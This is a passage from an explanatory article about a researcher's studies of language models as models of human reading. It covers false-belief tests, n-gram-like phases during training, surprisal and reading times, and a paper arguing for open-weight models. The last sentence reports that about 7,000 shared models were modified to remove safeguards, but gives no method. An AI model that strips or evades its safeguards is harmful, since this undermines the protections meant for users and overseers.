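They tested the method on several sets of materials, including the English sentences Michaelov and colleagues had used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the method matched or beat sentence probabilities at every distinction, and its advantage held for the deliberately misleading pairs.

One of their examples uses Gemma 2 9B, the model with the lowest English score in the table. Only 5% of people thought it possible that someone is about to "clean a cloud". The estimate based on the model's activations was 9%, while the one based on its probabilities was 57%. The low scores in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* therefore show a weakness in the models' predictions, but they are poor evidence that the models have learned nothing about what is possible.

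### Where David thinks the wine is

Readers also keep track of what characters know. In one test passage, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The right word is "garage", though the wine is in the fridge. In another version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so the right word is "fridge".

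Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran 192 such passages through 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The passages came from an earlier study of GPT-3 by Trott, Jones and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). For each passage the researchers calculated:

log-odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

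A positive value means that the model favors "garage". In 14 of the 41 models (34%), this value depended significantly on whether David had seen the wine being moved. Such a model is sensitive to what David knows but may still favor the wrong word. When scored only on which word was more probable, the best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%. People were right about 82.7% of the time.

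Larger models scored about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. In a separate test of seven larger models, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but none scored above 73.4%.

No model's log-odds could fully account for the answers of the 613 people in the original experiment. Adding information about what the character had seen to the log-odds always improved the prediction of people's answers. These models had trained on far more text than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, so people probably draw on something else, perhaps social experience. But the failure of 41 models can't prove that text lacks the necessary information, especially as larger models came closer.

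The models did reproduce a smaller effect. People chose the original location (the garage, in this example) more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The size of this human effect was near the middle of the models' range. The models probably show it because writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, a pattern that can be learned from text. Language statistics could be enough to explain this effect.

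### Word probabilities and an assistant's answers

The models in these studies mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measure only the probabilities the models give to particular words. A current assistant has had further training in answering questions, and it may write out its reasoning before replying. It could correctly explain that a brake can't issue a parking ticket even if the underlying network still gave "brake" a higher probability than "explorer".

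Trott and colleagues tested part of this difference by rephrasing the passages as questions for the 21 models in their sample trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. But the researchers still measured the models' predictions of the next word, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one at answering questions about images. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger one recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost, and its median disadvantage fell to zero. It was still clearly worse in about a quarter of the cases.

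Researchers also tested a more recent assistant, GPT-5, on false beliefs, using different materials, in a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked it how likely a character was to look in each of several containers, and it gave about 100% to the place where the character believed the object to be. People who know the true location tend to let that knowledge influence their answers, but GPT-5 showed no such bias. Because it did better than people at the task, it was a poor match for their behavior. The original version of the task dates from 2007, so GPT-5 may have encountered it in training.

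Nobody appears to have published a test of 2026 models on the sentences from Michaelov's studies, so it is unclear how many of these failures remain. It would be hard to repeat the tests exactly on many commercial models because, as Hu and Levy pointed out, the companies that run them often limit access to the probabilities.

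## What did his MIT work find about training, reading and open models?

At MIT, Michaelov spent much of his time studying how a language model's predictions change as it trains. A model predicts reading speed better early in its training than when it is finished, and this led him to a new proposal about reading.

### Frequency, n-grams and similarity

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked how closely a few simple statistics could reproduce a model's predictions at each point in its training. Take the word "pepper" in "She finished the soup with salt and pepper". They would use three statistics to estimate the probability a model gives it:

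- Its frequency in the training text, which is fairly low.
- Its 5-gram probability, or how often it follows "soup with salt and". If the whole sequence never occurs in the training text, the calculation falls back on "with salt and pepper", and then on shorter sequences.
- The similarity between its meaning and the meanings of the earlier words, estimated from lists of numbers like those in the N400 studies. "Soup" and "salt" should make this high.

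The researchers needed models with many saved checkpoints. The Pythia transformers and an open replication of GPT-2 had them, but as far as the team knew, no Mamba or RWKV models did. They therefore trained 18 small models called Parc (for "parallel architecture"), six each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV designs. All three designs were trained on the same text in the same order, so the training data could not explain any difference between them. The whole analysis covered 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on more than 110,000 words, in sentences that were not in any of the models' training data.

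All the models followed much the same course during training. Their probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones weakened, especially in the larger models. From training step 80 onward, the Parc models' predictions at the same step correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between models of different designs.

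The three statistics overlap, since common words also tend to have higher 5-gram probabilities. To separate their effects, the team fitted a regression to each checkpoint:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity

The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how strongly the model's predictions follow each statistic when the other two stay the same. They change in three phases. First, the weight on frequency climbs steeply from about zero, and the weight on similarity also rises. Then the weight on frequency falls while the weight on 5-gram probability rises. Finally, all the weights begin to level off.

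According to the abstract, the three statistics "explain" up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. In a regression, this word has a narrow meaning:

R² = 1 − (variance of the formula's errors / variance of the model's log-probabilities)

If a model's log-probabilities have a variance of 10 across the test words and the formula's errors have a variance of 0.2, the formula explains 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98). Someone who knew only the three statistics could reconstruct the model's log-probabilities almost exactly. This close fit doesn't show that the network calculates those statistics internally, although other research has found parts of the Pythia models that work like 2-gram predictors.

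The 98% figure also comes from a brief early stage of training. The formula fitted best, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model, when the weight on frequency peaked and the model had learned little beyond which words are common. The fit then dropped, most of all in the largest models, which were by then starting to do better than smaller ones on standard tests. After the first steps of training, R² never fell below 0.5, which is still high for three crude statistics. But up to half of the variance in a large trained model's predictions remains unexplained, and this presumably includes much of what makes the model useful.

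Michaelov and colleagues suggested that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause of the phases. A strong interpretation is that any system trained this way must go through n-gram-like prediction before it learns anything more abstract. Their evidence shows that the pattern is regular, but not that it is inevitable. They tested only three designs, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on about 2 billion tokens.

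### "The athlete near the bikes"

An average test score can hide phases like these. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied how language models learn to match a verb to its subject. People sometimes make the verb agree with a nearer noun instead, as in "the athletes near the bike knows". Psychologists call this error agreement attraction, and language models make it too.

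The researchers used small Pythia models, with ten training runs for each size, and counted a model as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Average accuracy hardly improved for the first 256 to 512 training steps, but the researchers found large changes well before then when they looked at each kind of sentence separately. For the verb "to be", the models at first nearly always gave "is", the more common form, a higher probability than "are". They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, and only later, to varying degrees, to the subject.

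The table shows why an average can miss this. It scores three imaginary models, each of which follows one rule perfectly.

| Sentence opening | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right | right |
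| Average | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that moves from the first rule to the second has learned something about English, but its average doesn't change, and it gets worse at sentences like "The athlete near the bikes".

The other verbs fit the same account. The plural form "admire" is more common than "admires", so the models preferred the plural early on with these verbs. The models split some singular forms into two pieces, so they had to look back two places instead of one to predict the second piece from the noun. With verbs split this way, the nearest-noun phase generally came later. This is expected if models learn longer n-grams as they train, but Michaelov and Arnett left open whether the models were using n-gram statistics or just getting better at using longer contexts. The study was exploratory and covered a single English construction.

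They also suggested that n-gram-like prediction may be part of the reason models usually write grammatically, since related words tend to be close together. Researchers usually treat n-gram statistics as a nuisance that lets a model pass a grammar test without having learned the grammar.

### When better models predict reading worse

For some years, evidence suggested that the better a model predicted words, the better it would predict how long people spend reading them. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) compared over two dozen models and found that this was generally true. Later studies found that the largest transformers fit reading times worse than smaller ones do. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) investigated whether this was because the large models had already seen the test passages in training,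 which would make their surprisal too low. They concluded that it was not.

In the last of Michaelov's dissertation papers to appear, published in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, he and Bergen tested whether surprisal's ability to predict the N400 shows the same decline. They calculated surprisal with Pythia models and compared it with data from nine N400 studies and four reading-time datasets. Surprisal became a better predictor of reading time during the first 2 billion tokens of training. After that, it got worse as training continued, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

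The N400 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Surprisal predicted it poorly for the first 2 billion tokens of training and did not improve. After that, predictions improved with more training and larger models, and larger models gained more from the extra training. The N400 results are also statistically stronger, with p-values of 0.0001 or less for the separate effects of size and training, compared with about 0.03 for the reading-time results.

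Tests of the models' other abilities suggest that the two measures may differ because reading time depends more on surface patterns and the N400 more on meaning. The models made most of their progress in simple next-word prediction during the first 2 billion tokens, and later improved at producing text that makes sense. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model that predicts one human measure well will also predict another.

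### The n-gram hypothesis

A Pythia model reaches 2 billion tokens at step 1,000 of its training. The 2025 study found that its predictions most resemble 2-gram and 3-gram probabilities at about this point. Michaelov and Levy hypothesized that simple n-gram statistics shape how long people spend on each word of ordinary text, and that a model therefore fits reading times best when its predictions are most n-gram-like.

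Their argument for this starts with timing. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before their eyes first leave it. The eyes take up to about 40 milliseconds to jump to the next word, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare a jump. Suppose a reader's eyes land on one word, stay for 250 milliseconds, jump to the next word and stay there for 250 milliseconds too. The brain must start preparing to leave the second word this long after the eyes first landed on the first:

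250 + 40 + 250 − 110 = 430 milliseconds

Michaelov and Levy put the maximum at 450 milliseconds. Either way, the N400 to the first word is still under way, and the later brain responses associated with fitting a word into the sentence have not begun, so the time spent on the second word can hardly depend on a complete understanding of everything before it. An n-gram prediction is quick enough because it only requires the brain to have recognized the previous word or two.

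They first calculated n-gram surprisal from six collections of text, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared it with reading times in the Provo Corpus, which contains the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. Word frequency and 2-gram surprisal generally had the strongest correlations with reading time, and the correlation fell with each step from 3-grams to 5-grams. With larger collections, longer n-grams tended to fit worse, while shorter ones fit slightly better or no differently. This is evidence against the idea that models fit reading times badly only because they have learned from far more text than any person reads.

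The researchers next tested checkpoints of ten Pythia models. For each checkpoint, they measured how closely the model's surprisal followed n-gram surprisal and how closely it followed reading time, then correlated the two measures across checkpoints. The correlation was 0.993 for 2-grams and the time readers spend on a word before first leaving it. They repeated the analysis with two more families of models and with recordings of 14 people reading a novel. For every combination of model family, dataset and reading measure, at least one of the three shortest n-grams gave a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

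These figures measure how closely a model's resemblance to n-grams and its fit to reading time change together, not how well n-grams predict reading time. Any other property of the models that peaks at the same point in training would produce a similar correlation. In one of the added model families, word frequency alone did about as well as 2-grams and 3-grams, so it is not clear which simple statistic matters most. At their best, neural models fit reading times slightly better than the raw n-grams did. Michaelov and Levy thought this might be because neural models make better estimates for rare sequences, or because they also respond to similarity in meaning.

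They limited the hypothesis to ordinary text, whose writers generally try to be clear. Psychologists' test sentences are often deliberately difficult, and words much further back are known to affect how people read them. The researchers also did not claim that people never use more complex statistics, since the N400 results suggest that people do.

Other researchers have found a related pattern in the series of layers through which a transformer processes text. Normally only the last layer produces the prediction. Surprisal calculated from earlier layers fitted fast responses such as eye movements better, while surprisal from later layers fitted slower responses such as the N400 better. A large model may therefore still contain the simpler predictions that match reading time, even though its final output doesn't. This supports the broad idea that fast responses depend on shallower processing,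 but it doesn't show that the processing consists of n-grams.

### How open must a model be?

Michaelov could not have done these studies with a typical commercial model, because he needed saved checkpoints, exact probabilities and, for the n-gram comparisons, the training text. The March 2026 paper on open models gives general advice based on such needs, and is the clearest published result of his work at CREOS. His stated views on AI are mostly about research methods, and he does not appear to have published a position on its long-term risks.

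The paper describes three main threats to conclusions drawn from closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service:

- The company can change the system, so other researchers may be unable to test the same version.
- An answer may owe something to hidden instructions, filters, a memory of earlier chats or a web search. Researchers then can't tell how much credit the language model itself deserves.
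- The service usually returns only text, without the probabilities of other possible answers or the network's internal states.

The missing probabilities matter in tests like this one. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual but workable choice, while "water" would be impossible. A researcher can't tell whether the model gives "leaves" the higher probability from its top answer alone, which may be neither word. Turning the test into a question changes the task and probably favors larger models with more training in answering questions. Many closed models are of this kind, so the change could give them an unfair advantage over open ones.

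Michaelov's own *Strong Prediction* illustrates the problem, because it depended on surprisal from GPT-3, a closed model that its owner has since retired. The 2026 paper reports that no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 is known to give researchers the probability of any word they choose.

They concluded that closed models are generally unsuitable for measuring what models can do, comparing models or explaining how they work. They also argued that a closed model's better reported performance is not enough reason to choose it. But they made several exceptions. A closed model's success can show that a task is possible, or set a provisional standard for other models. Scientists can use one to find a solution, such as a mathematical proof, that they then check independently. Research on how AI affects people, including possible harms, should generally use the systems people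 actually use.

The authors advise researchers to use an open-weight model if possible, and otherwise to identify the threats, reduce them and explain their choice. They want reviewers to treat failure to do this as valid grounds for rejecting a paper, and they supply a checklist for journals and conferences. They accept that open weights don't guarantee good science. If the training data is secret, for instance, the model may already have seen the test questions. The safest choices are models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also release the training data, code and checkpoints.

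Other researchers share this concern. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) likewise urged psychologists to prioritize open models and to agree on standards for reporting how they use them. Much research already depends on open weights. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used models in ways that require access to the weights.

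Still, the advice has a drawback when the best models are closed. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put open-weight models "a few months behind" closed ones. *Beyond the Binary*, from February 2026, describes a rapidly closing gap. This lag hardly matters for studies of how people process language, especially as some of the best models of reading time are small and only partly trained. It matters much more for claims about what AI can't do, because an open model's failure is weak evidence that the best closed model would fail too.

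The exception for showing that something is possible doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often the closed assistant its doctors already use gives bad advice. One recorded mistake proves that mistakes happen, but not how often, and an open model's error rate may be quite different. The hospital needs to measure the closed product, even if an update makes the result obsolete within months. The checklist allows such studies with a strong justification. In these cases, the advice to researchers limits in practice what they claim and how long they expect it to hold, but doesn't rule out the study.

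A scientist choosing among existing models can follow the paper's recommendations without taking a side on whether companies should release the weights of their most powerful models. Casper counted roughly 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had modified specifically to remove safeguards.
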